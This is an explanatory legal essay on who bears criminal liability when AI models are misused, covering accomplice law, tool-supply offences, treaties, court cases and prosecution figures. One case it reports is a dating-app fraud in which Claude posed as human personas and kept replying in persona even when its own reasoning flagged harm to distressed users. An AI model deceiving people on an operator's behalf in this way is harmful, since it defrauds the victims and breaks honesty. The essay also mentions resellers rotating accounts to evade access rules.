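# Criminal liability for AI misuse and the responsibility of model developers

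## Who answers when AI is misused

Criminal liability for AI misuse determines whom the state can punish when someone uses an AI model to commit a crime. The person who instructed the model is the obvious candidate, but a company trained it, and others may have sold access to it, built it into an app or run the servers behind it. Governments have recently been creating offences for misusing AI and for supplying the means to do so. Separate rules require the companies that train models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether the new offences shift responsibility away from those companies, partly because they mean different things by "responsibility".

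### One fraud and everyone in it

In April 2026 an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States, and most of the profiles on them were fake. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its AI model Claude wrote the conversation for about three-quarters of the profiles, under instructions from the studio never to disclose that the personas were automated. The other profiles belonged to real gig workers, whom the studio paid to do what a chatbot could not, such as appear on a live video call or follow a customer on social media. Customers had a message quota and bought coins to refill it. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly ninety per person. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation and include people who paid nothing. Anthropic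 gives no total for the money lost.

A developer is the company or person that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it. Anthropic was one developer in this story, but not the only one. The studio also used a smaller model from another developer to suggest replies for the gig workers to tap, and an image model to make the profile pictures.

The studio got access to Anthropic's models through resellers in China, who rotated accounts to get round Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves. Such a reseller is a facilitator, someone who helps others commit crimes, for example by selling a tool, an account or a service. Whether the reseller also committed a crime depends on what its staff knew or intended. The studio also relied on hosts, running its back end on Google Cloud and distributing its apps through Apple's and Google's stores. To fool the stores' reviewers, it made one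 piece of the interface active only while a store was reviewing the app.

The studio is the company offering the model in a product. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law for practitioners, calls such a company an integrator. Most integrators are innocent, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. The studio was also the user, the person who gives the model instructions, because it wrote the prompt that set up the deception. The victims, in a literal sense, were using Claude too, without knowing it.

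In other cases different people fill these roles. Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude as a "high EQ model" for people writing romance-scam messages. The bot's operator was the facilitator and the scammers were the users. Anthropic also found someone in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it in packages costing $400 to $1,200. That person was Anthropic's user and the buyers' facilitator. Some facilitators build the criminal product themselves. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* covers the man behind a site that used AI to fake identity documents. A Manhattan judge thought the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment.

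Such misuse is not limited to Claude. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters report, describes ChatGPT accounts behind a fake dating service for Indonesian men. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, estimated that the service probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Being the user does not settle whether someone is guilty. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. Some members also used it to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish anyone's individual circumstances, but a few of the people typing the prompts may have been trafficking victims forced to do it.

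According to Anthropic, the company itself ended the dating-app operation by banning the accounts and passing its findings to other AI companies and to Apple and Google. Its description of the case mentions no arrest, lawsuit or fine.

### Crimes, civil claims and regulatory duties

The law could have held people in that chain responsible in three ways. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can send people to prison. In a civil claim, the injured person sues, usually for compensation, and only has to show that their version is more likely than not. A Canadian tribunal decided a small civil claim in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which does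 not require proof of intent to mislead.

A regulatory duty is an obligation to a public authority, which can investigate and fine a company without waiting for a victim to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation in January 2026 into whether the social media platform X had failed in its duties under the Online Safety Act, after sexualised deepfakes (realistic images, videos or recordings fabricated with AI) of women and children spread there. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Macfarlanes also notes that, until the government closed a loophole, it was unclear whether the Act covered companies that build generative AI tools.

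All three routes can apply to the same facts. The dating-app studio could in principle face a fraud prosecution, refund claims from customers and a penalty from a consumer regulator, and none would rule out the others.

Criminal punishment mostly comes after the harm and works, if at all, by deterring later offenders, whereas a duty to assess and reduce risk applies before anyone has misused anything. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) compares downstream crimes, which are offences aimed at users or facilitators, with upstream duties on developers. It draws an analogy with money laundering, where states treat criminal use of a bank's services as a business risk that the bank must manage, without waiting to prove that the bank conspired with a launderer. Fiorinelli and Zucca prefer this approach to prosecution for AI companies, partly because a company can read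 in advance what the authorities expect of it. They would reserve criminal law for companies that are really complicit. Their argument is about legal design, and they do not measure how much crime either approach prevents.

Timing is an imperfect guide to the type of law. Under some tool-supply offences, which cover making or selling tools meant for crime, a court can convict the seller before any buyer has used the tool. Regulators often start enforcing a preventive duty only after a scandal.

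### The mental element

A crime normally has two parts, a criminal act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). A courier who delivers a parcel without knowing that it contains drugs has done the act but, in most legal systems, has not committed the crime. The dating-app studio, by contrast, sent false messages to get money and knew that they were false.

American lawyers rank the mental elements of offences, and the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template statute from which many states borrowed, uses the four levels below. An offence that requires a higher level is harder for the prosecutor to prove. The examples show only a state of mind. Whether the conduct would be criminal depends on which level the offence requires.

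| Mental element | What it means | A developer with that state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The accused wants the crime to happen | Tunes a model to write scam messages and advertises it to scammers |
| Knowledge | The accused is aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal | Reads an account's logs, recognises a fraud and goes on serving the account |
| Recklessness | The accused sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason | Receives repeated warnings about a specific kind of fraud and turns down a workable safeguard |
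| Negligence | The accused misses a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Releases a model without considering how criminals might use it |

Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids finding out the truth as knowing it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and it means a developer cannot safely protect itself by refusing to look at its logs. In a few areas, such as export controls, American prosecutors may also have to prove that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. A small number of offences, known as strict liability offences, have no mental element.

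The hard cases for developers fall between knowing about a crime and intending it. Anthropic and OpenAI know that some of their customers are criminals, since they publish reports about them. But knowing that crime happens somewhere on a service is different from knowing about a particular fraud, and neither is the same as wanting that fraud to succeed. In American federal law, accomplice liability, which covers people who help with someone else's crime, generally requires wanting the crime to succeed.

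A developer that did not intend to help anyone commit a crime could still be liable for offences that require only recklessness. Just Security illustrates this with *People v. Knoller*, a California case about two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. The owner had experienced about thirty incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other animals or got out of control. She had been advised to muzzle them and admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but she walked them unmuzzled anyway. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and in 2007 the California Supreme Court held that the mental element was awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. California calls this implied malice, which is more serious than ordinary recklessness, but Just Security applies the pattern of ignored warnings to AI. On that reading, a developer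 would risk liability if it received credible, repeated warnings that its model was helping to cause a specific and serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Software is very different from dogs, and Just Security itself rates the current risk to developers as low.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts must attribute to it the state of mind of someone who works for it. In the United States the rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), in which the government prosecuted a railway and its assistant traffic manager for paying illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The Supreme Court held that a corporation is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. So a single salesperson at an AI company who knowingly sold accounts to a fraud ring to meet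 a target could, on the face of it, make the company guilty. English courts have traditionally counted a state of mind as the company's only when somebody very senior had it, though Parliament widened the test for economic crimes in 2023. The usual punishment is a fine, since a company cannot be jailed. Unlike a regulatory fine, a criminal fine means that a court has found the company guilty of a crime.

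The 1909 rule, which attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, is awkward to apply when a model does the work. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning text pointed to the harm, including in exchanges where a customer had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but Claude still replied in persona. Under the rule, Anthropic presumably did not know about the fraud at that moment, because a model is not an employee and no employee had yet read the text. As companies hand decisions to AI agents, Just Security expects courts to face a version of this question, namely whether an agent's acts can fall within the scope of its "employment".

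### Four senses in which responsibility could shift

People who say that responsibility has shifted away from developers may mean a change in laws, enforcement, politics or public opinion. Whether it has shifted can depend on which of these they mean, even within a single case.

In an invented British case, a man uses a chatbot to make sexual images of a colleague and posts them online. A court convicts him of one of the new deepfake offences. The company that trained the model also runs the platform where the images appeared, so the legal gap for firms that only build tools does not apply to it. The company has a turnover of £500 million, and Ofcom then fines it less than the £50 million maximum.

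Responsibility shifts in the legal sense when lawmakers or judges remove liability that the developer used to have. The change is recorded in a public text, such as a liability shield, which is a rule protecting a developer from liability for what others do with its model, or a judgment that the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm. In the invented case, Ofcom's fine shows that at least one of the company's duties survived the man's conviction, but not whether the company could still be held liable in other ways. Parliament could have abolished the colleague's right to sue the company in the same month, and Ofcom could still have imposed the same fine.

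In the practical sense, responsibility shifts from developers to users when authorities change whom they pursue, even if the law stays the same. The sign of such a shift would be rising prosecutions of users while investigations of developers decline or stall despite apparent breaches. A single fine against a developer is weak evidence against a shift, and a higher count of cases against users is weak evidence for one, because users vastly outnumber developers. A single conviction doesn't settle much either. In November 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026) reported the sentencing of a man who had used AI cloning software to trick the makers of a memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency, out of about $260,000 in a fake endorsement deal. The lack of punishment for the software's developer would be evidence of a shift only if the developer had broken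 some rule.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has, after users of X got its chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. She argues that the risk-management duties already in force for X should have helped to prevent this. But her criticism is of weak enforcement against companies, which shifts responsibility to users in practice only if the authorities are also turning their effort to users.

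In the political sense, lawmakers come to treat punishing users as enough. The sign would be a bill on developers' duties that stalls or dies while its opponents cite the new user offence as the reason. The invented fine wouldn't show this, because Ofcom would be applying a law that Parliament had passed years earlier, so the evidence would be what ministers said next. In reality, British ministers were also acting against companies in January 2026. On the day Ofcom announced its investigation of X, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government was bringing into force a law against companies supplying tools that make deepfakes.

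In the moral sense, responsibility shifts if people blame the developer less once they learn that the user has gone to prison. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same story, telling only one about the conviction, and asking both how much they blame the company. The invented case would make the result hard to interpret because it also includes a fine. The conviction might lower blame while the fine raised it, or the fine might persuade people that the company had been punished enough. The wording of the question also matters, because people asked to divide a hundred points of blame between the user and the company can't blame one more without blaming the other less, when many would blame both in full.

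### The question and the rival answers

People disagree about whether criminal offences for users and facilitators, and the way authorities enforce them, relieve developers of responsibility in any of these senses. Those who think they do say that convicting a fraudster is quick and visible, and lets politicians and police show results while they leave alone the one company that could have stopped thousands of similar frauds at once. Those who disagree reply that one party's guilt does not reduce another's. Having an accomplice does not make the main offender less guilty, as Just Security notes, and convicting the main offender does not excuse the accomplice. Fiorinelli and Zucca also regard criminal offences for users as compatible with duties for developers.

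In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible when other people misuse them. If he is right, developers of general-purpose models were never criminally responsible for strangers' frauds, so a new offence for users would not reduce their criminal liability. But his view concerns only criminal guilt, and someone could hold it and still want regulators to fine a developer that never checked how criminals might use its model.

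## Accomplice liability and tool-supply offences

Galeotti's view that the author of a neutral tool should not answer for a stranger's misuse of it fairly summarises American accomplice law, which depends on what the helper wanted. It does not describe tool-supply offences well. In Britain, a seller who merely believes that customers will probably use a program for hacking can go to prison for selling it, even if no customer does.

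### Helping, agreeing, encouraging and supplying

To convict someone as an accomplice to a federal crime in the United States, prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the crime, that the accused did something to help, and that the accused intended the crime to succeed. The intent must cover the whole crime. SCOTUSblog's *Rosemond v. United States* summarises a 2014 ruling that a participant in a drug deal is an accomplice to carrying a gun during the deal only if he knew beforehand that another participant would have one.

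English courts also require an intention to help, but a helper can have that intention without caring whether the crime happens. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator noticed that a lorry carrying the Board's coal was too heavy for the road and gave the driver his ticket anyway. The High Court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding and abetting the driver's offence. One of the judges, Patrick Devlin, said that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he is interested only in the money.

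Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. American prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly joined the agreement and intended that someone carry out the crime. Many statutes also require that one of the conspirators took a step towards the crime, but it need not happen. Doing business with a criminal is not by itself conspiracy, which has made the charge hard to prove against large companies. Just Security recounts how the Justice Department charged FedEx in 2014 with conspiring with illegal online pharmacies, whose drugs it kept delivering despite repeated official warnings. The department dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted whether it could prove that FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally.

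England has separate offences, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, of encouraging or assisting a crime. The accused must have done something capable of helping, and must either have intended to help or have believed that the crime would happen and that the act would help it. A supplier who is sure that a customer will commit either fraud or blackmail, without knowing which, can also be guilty. Acting reasonably in the circumstances is a defence.

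Tool-supply offences differ from all of these because the supply is itself the crime.

| Route to guilt | What the prosecutor must prove | Must someone commit the main crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice liability (US federal law) | An act that helps, and an intention that the crime succeed | Yes |
| Conspiracy (US federal law) | Knowingly joining an agreement, and an intention that someone carry out the crime | No |
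| Encouraging or assisting (England) | An act capable of helping, with either an intention to help or a belief that the crime will happen and that the act will help | No |
| Tool supply (UK hacking tools) | Supplying a tool, with either an intention that someone use it for computer crime or a belief that such use is likely | No |

### Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act

The British offence is in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*. It covers tools for three other crimes in the same Act: gaining unauthorised access to a computer, impairing a computer without authority, and causing or risking serious damage through unauthorised acts. An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so a short script or a list of stolen passwords is enough.

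Under subsection (1), a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering an article "intending it to be used" for one of those crimes, or to assist in one. On the facts Anthropic published, the person in Britain who wrote ransomware with Claude and sold it in packages would fit this description as soon as they first advertised it, whether or not a buyer ever locked anyone's files.

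Subsection (2) applies to anyone who supplies or offers an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for computer crime. It does not require intention, so a seller who believes his customers will probably misuse the article is guilty even if he does not want them to. The subsection does not cover making or adapting an article, so a researcher who writes an attack program and keeps it to herself commits no offence under it, however dangerous she thinks the program is.

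Subsection (3) makes it an offence to obtain an article either intending to use it for computer crime or with a view to someone supplying it for that purpose. Parliament's original text of 2006, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, covered only people who obtained tools for onward supply, so a hacker who downloaded a kit for his own use fell outside subsection (3) until Parliament extended it in 2015. Now a user who gets a model to write malware, and intends to launch it, has probably committed an offence before launching it. The maximum sentence for any of these offences is two years.

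Making or supplying articles for use in fraud is an offence under the Fraud Act 2006, not section 3A, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. A British supplier of software built for romance scams would face that charge.

### Dual-use tools

Subsection (2) poses a difficulty because many serious security tools are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and criminal uses. An administrator can use a password cracker to find out which colleagues have weak passwords, and a thief can use the same program to get into their email.

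Prosecutors have dealt with this mainly through guidance. The Computer Crime Research Center reported in 2008 on the first guidance for section 3A, which told prosecutors to establish criminal intent and to find out whether a tool had a legitimate purpose, was widely installed and was sold commercially. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found the guidance generally acceptable but objected to the question about commercial sale, since much legitimate software is free. His objection applies equally to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Later guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service also warns prosecutors about dual-use programs. To interpret "likely", it tells them to consider what the tool can do and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Circulating a program to a vetted list of security professionals therefore looks better than posting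 it openly.

Guidance does not bind a court, however, and the wording of subsection (2) is a problem for AI companies. A developer that has many millions of users and publishes reports about the hackers among them clearly believes that someone will use its model to break into a computer. If "likely to be used" refers to the model as a whole, the company is committing an offence, and by the same reasoning so is every laptop manufacturer. If the phrase refers to each copy or account, the chance of criminal use is usually tiny. The second reading is much more sensible, but it depends on common sense and prosecutorial restraint, because the statute contains no exception for general-purpose tools.

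It is also unclear what the company supplies. Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives a program, but the customer of a hosted model receives only its answers. When an answer is working malware, that code seems to be the "article". Liability would then depend on what someone at the company believed about that one exchange, which in most cases no employee had read.

International treaties regulate dual-use tools according to their design. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty, requires states to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program that is "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. The supplier must also intend that someone use it for such a crime. For passwords and access codes, which have no design to examine, the treaty requires only the criminal intention. Possessing any of these items with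 the same intention is also an offence, though states may require a minimum number for liability. Article 6 excludes authorised testing and protection of computer systems, and states can opt out of everything except the ban on selling or distributing passwords and codes.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that a tool met this test. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intention alone. They compromised on tools designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

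The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains nearly the same rule in Article 11. Both treaties' rules cover only tools for hacking, interception and interference with data or systems. The UN convention also has articles on online fraud and on sharing intimate images without consent, but it does not require states to ban tools for those crimes.

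Neither article covers a general-purpose model, because nobody designed it primarily for hacking, but both probably cover a model that someone has retrained on malware and advertised on a criminal forum. Section 3A is wider than either treaty, which is allowed because treaties of this kind set a minimum. It applies whatever the tool was designed for, and under subsection (2) belief can replace intention.

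### The need for a principal offence

Accomplice liability, unlike a tool-supply offence, depends on a principal offence, the crime that the accomplice helped someone else commit. The principal does not have to be convicted, and may even have been acquitted. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an oil company manager's conviction for aiding a tax official's acceptance of illegal payments, although another jury had acquitted the official over some of the same payments. But the prosecutor must still prove at the accomplice's trial that somebody committed the crime.

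Making it a crime to use a tool in a certain way can also make the tool's supplier criminally liable. Suppose that making a sexual deepfake of an adult is lawful in some state, and that a company there builds an app for the purpose and advertises it with pictures of celebrities. The company may face civil claims, but it is not an accomplice, because its customers are committing no crime. The legislature then makes it an offence to create such an image without consent, in a statute that does not mention companies. If the company keeps selling the app as before, it is now helping its customers to commit crimes, and its advertisements are evidence that it wants them to. In American federal law, accomplice liability extends to new crimes automatically, because one general statute makes anyone who aids a federal crime punishable as if they had committed it.

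Britain has gone further and in 2026 was also creating offences for suppliers of such image tools. Even a law that targets only users immediately adds to developers' possible liability, since a developer can be an accomplice to the users' offence. The addition is small, because hardly any developer of a general-purpose model has the mental element required of an accomplice.

### What a general-purpose developer knows and wants

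The American rule that an accomplice must want the crime goes back to the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and prosecutors charged Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of them. Judge Learned Hand reviewed centuries of definitions of accomplice liability and concluded that they had nothing to do with how probable the later crime was. An accomplice must "in some sort associate himself with the venture" and try to make it succeed. Peoni had been paid and had no interest in what Regno did next, so the court reversed the conviction. Under section 3A(2) of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, by contrast, a supplier who believes criminal use is likely can be guilty without having a stake in it.

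In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied Hand's idea to companies with millions of customers. In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had treated the group like any other user, nobody alleged that the gunman planned the attack on their services, and the family could point to no duty to remove customers who were using their services for illegal purposes. The family's more specific allegation, that Google had reviewed and approved Islamic State videos and shared advertising money with their makers, also failed, partly because the complaint did not say how much money was shared or how many accounts were involved.

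Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument by Mexico against seven American gun manufacturers. Federal law protects gun makers from lawsuits over other people's crimes, except when the makers themselves knowingly broke the law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the companies had aided dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. The Court had little doubt that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the rogue dealers or given reason to think that the manufacturers could. The manufacturers also sold to everyone on the same terms. The justices unanimously dismissed the claim, without deciding whether the traffickers' own crimes would have counted as a superseding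 cause. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

The Court contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which it had upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. A typical doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold a Dr Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

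A company that sells general access to an AI model looks much more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. It knows that some of its users will offend, but not who or when, and their crimes bring it little gain and damage its reputation. Just Security's comparison of FedEx with the classified-advertising site Backpage suggests that this could change if the company gave detailed help that was useful mainly to criminals and central to its business. Backpage's staff reworded prostitution advertisements to help the advertisers evade the police, then published them. They also coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation, and the company pursued that market after a rival left it. FedEx delivered parcels for illegal pharmacies as it did for everyone else. An AI company would be acting like Backpage if it taught users how to get round its model's safeguards or sought out customers who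 wanted the model for crime.

The comparison with Twitter is weak in one respect, because a company hosting an AI model can read the conversations. The gun makers were two steps away from the dealers. Once a safety team has flagged an account and read its logs, the developer knows who is committing the fraud and when. If it then bans the account, as Anthropic did with the dating-app studio, it is in no danger of liability. If it does nothing, only the requirement of intention protects it. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it "far from clear" that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms could ever be enough, so an American developer would probably not be liable. An English prosecutor could cite the case of the weighbridge operator, who also knew what the driver in front of him was about to do.

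American courts rarely treat a failure to act as aiding a crime unless the accused had a separate duty to act. Even a regulatory duty might not make a developer liable, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Taamneh* that a duty to remove the users would not have turned the companies' distant inaction into substantial help. The English offences of encouraging or assisting are stricter, because failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty can count as assistance. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer intended to assist a crime or believed that one would be committed.

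### Civil rulings and criminal guilt

*Taamneh* and the gun case were civil lawsuits, and the Court dismissed both before anyone had heard evidence. They are not equally useful as guides to criminal guilt. Under the terrorism statute in *Taamneh*, a defendant is liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance". Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so weak evidence of one calls for strong evidence of the other. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove both the intention and the act beyond reasonable doubt, and a great deal of help does not make up for a missing intention. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* notes some uncertainty over how far the civil reasoning carries over to criminal charges. Freshfields, a law firm, found trial courts divided even on how to apply it in civil cases.

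The gun ruling is the better guide. Mexico could overcome the manufacturers' statutory immunity only by showing that they had aided crimes, so the Court applied the criminal test itself, including Hand's words from *Peoni*. Mexico failed even to allege this plausibly, so a prosecutor, who would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, would also fail on the same facts.

The most recent ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), is about copyright. Cox supplies internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used for illegal sharing. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Court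 held that Cox was not liable. A service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had made the rule too narrow. She gave the example of a customer who tells an internet provider that another provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him a new connection without risk of liability. Sotomayor would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun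 knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox would still have won, because the notices identified a household or a coffee shop, not the person sharing the music.

*Cox* is therefore less helpful to AI developers than it looks. Its two-part rule concerns copyright, and criminal courts can still infer an accomplice's intention from other evidence. Sotomayor's reason for absolving Cox would not protect a company that had read the incriminating conversation. But the majority also helped developers by repeating the general principle that when Congress wants to make one person civilly liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily says so. A new federal right to sue users therefore usually does not reach the people who helped them, whereas a new federal crime for users automatically exposes their accomplices to liability.

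### The Winny case

The closest parallel to a criminal trial of a general-purpose AI developer took place in Japan. Isamu Kaneko, a research assistant at the University of Tokyo, released a file-sharing program called Winny in 2002. Users could exchange files directly and almost anonymously, and many exchanged films, games and music. The police arrested two users in 2003 and Kaneko in 2004. Prosecutors charged Kaneko with abetting the two users' copyright offences, which were the principal offences.

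In 2006 the Kyoto District Court convicted Isamu Kaneko, who wrote the file-sharing program Winny, of abetting copyright infringement and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, holding that someone who releases software to the public abets infringement only by encouraging people to use it solely or mainly for that purpose. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011 but considered the High Court's test too narrow. It set out two situations in which the author of dual-use software is an accomplice. In one, the author knows that someone is about to commit a specific infringement and supplies the software anyway. In the other, it is highly probable that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the software will use it to infringe, and the author knows and accepts this.

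Kaneko came close to meeting the second test for guilt. About 40% of the files on the network appeared to be there without the copyright owners' permission, and the court accepted that this was more than an exceptional few. But he had repeatedly told people not to use Winny for infringement, and the majority, with one judge dissenting, acquitted him because it was not satisfied that he had realised how widespread infringement would be.

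The Japanese test is harsher than the American one because a developer can be guilty without wanting any user to break the law. The developers of the big chatbots should still be safe under it, since criminals are probably a very small minority of their users, though only the companies have the logs to check. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs would have almost no defence. Kaneko's defence would also be harder to make today. He could not see what people were doing with Winny, but a company that hosts its own model and publishes reports on misuse could not easily claim that the misuse was unexpected.

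### Three sellers

Suppose that an online shop sells lock picks to locksmiths and hobbyists, and knows that a burglar occasionally buys one. That knowledge alone does not make the shop an accomplice in the United States, England or Japan, and section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act is irrelevant because burglary is not a computer crime. Then a customer writes that he needs the picks tonight for his neighbour's house, and the shop sends them. If he breaks in, an English court could convict the shop as his accomplice. If he doesn't, it could still convict the shop of assisting burglary. In an American federal court, the shop would argue that it had no stake in the later crime, like the defendant in United States v. Peoni.

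A different seller offers a password cracker identical to one that security auditors use every day, but he advertises it on a forum for thieves as a way into strangers' email accounts. Under section 3A he is guilty as soon as he posts the advertisement. If a buyer then breaks into an account, the seller is probably also an accomplice under American law, because the advertisement shows his intent. The case against him is weaker under the Budapest Convention, since his lawyer could argue that nobody designed or adapted the program primarily for crime and that only the advertising was criminal.

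The last seller is a company with a general AI model and millions of customers, a few thousand of whom use it to write phishing emails and malware. The company looks for them and bans the ones it finds. It is not a conspirator or an accomplice, and under the Japanese test its criminal customers are an exceptional few. Only the literal reading of section 3A(2) threatens it. But suppose the safety team tells a sales manager that one large customer is running a phishing operation, and the police have already warned the company about the same customer. To keep the account, the manager offers a volume discount and raises the customer's usage limits. That is very close to what the pharmacy did for Dr Tate. Under the 1909 railway ruling, a court could attribute the manager's state of mind to the company.

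## Who has been prosecuted for helping cybercrime

Prosecutors could charge far more people with helping cybercrime than they do. Most of those they have charged either handed over their own bank accounts or ran a service that few honest customers would want. The official counts are patchy because many statistics count helpers and hackers together. The largest numbers by far come from China.

### Britain

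British prosecutors bring few computer-misuse cases of any kind. Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* uses parliamentary answers to list between 10 and 57 prosecutions a year under the whole Act from 2003 to 2015. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* puts the total at 422 for roughly the decade to 2018. In 2018, 51 people were prosecuted, of whom 45 were convicted and nine went to prison or youth custody. Police cautioned another 51. The law firm RPC counted 57 prosecutions in 2019, against 17,600 reported hacking cases, according to IT Pro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*. In 2020 the number of prosecutions fell to 45.

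These totals mix outside hackers with employees who abused access they already had, such as a Santander clerk who sent customers' details to her boyfriend. They also include an unclear number of cases under section 3A, the Act's tool-supply offence. The Ministry of Justice's *Cybercrime* (2021), a written answer to an MP, lists section 3A separately in the court data but gives no total. When another MP asked how many cybercriminals the courts had dealt with from 2022 to 2024, *Cybercrime* (2025) again referred him to the published tables. Based on the total for the whole Act, section 3A was the main charge against at most 45 people in 2020, and probably only a handful. Dorset Police logged six reports of people making or supplying hacking tools between January 2019 and November 2025, and most reports of hacking never reach a court.

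Two practices make the official numbers look even smaller. Hansard's *Computer Misuse Act* (2008), which gives the ministry's figures for 2006, notes that they count each defendant once, under the most serious charge (the "principal offence"). When hacking was a step towards another crime, such as blackmail, prosecutors normally charge only the other crime, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act prosecutions*.

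Section 3A statistics can omit a seller, as Adam Mudd's case shows. As a teenager he wrote Titanium Stresser, a program that floods websites with traffic until they fail, and rented it to customers who launched more than 1.7 million attacks. He admitted a section 3A offence, but also admitted launching attacks himself and concealing the proceeds. Those two crimes carry much longer maximum sentences, so a table of principal offences would probably list him under one of them. In 2017 a judge jailed him for two years, later cut to 21 months on appeal. In 2018 another judge gave two years to Goncalo Esteves, who sold programs for disguising malware and ran a website where customers could check whether antivirus software would still detect it.

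The more serious British cases involve fraud. Tejay Fletcher ran iSpoof, a website that let subscribers make phone calls appear to come from the victim's bank. Police put the losses at more than £100 million worldwide, including at least £43 million in Britain. Fletcher admitted making or supplying articles for use in fraud, encouraging or assisting fraud, and money-laundering offences. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to 13 years and four months. The site had about 59,000 users, too many for the police to pursue, so detectives started with those in Britain who had spent at least £100 in bitcoin. They arrested more than a hundred people.

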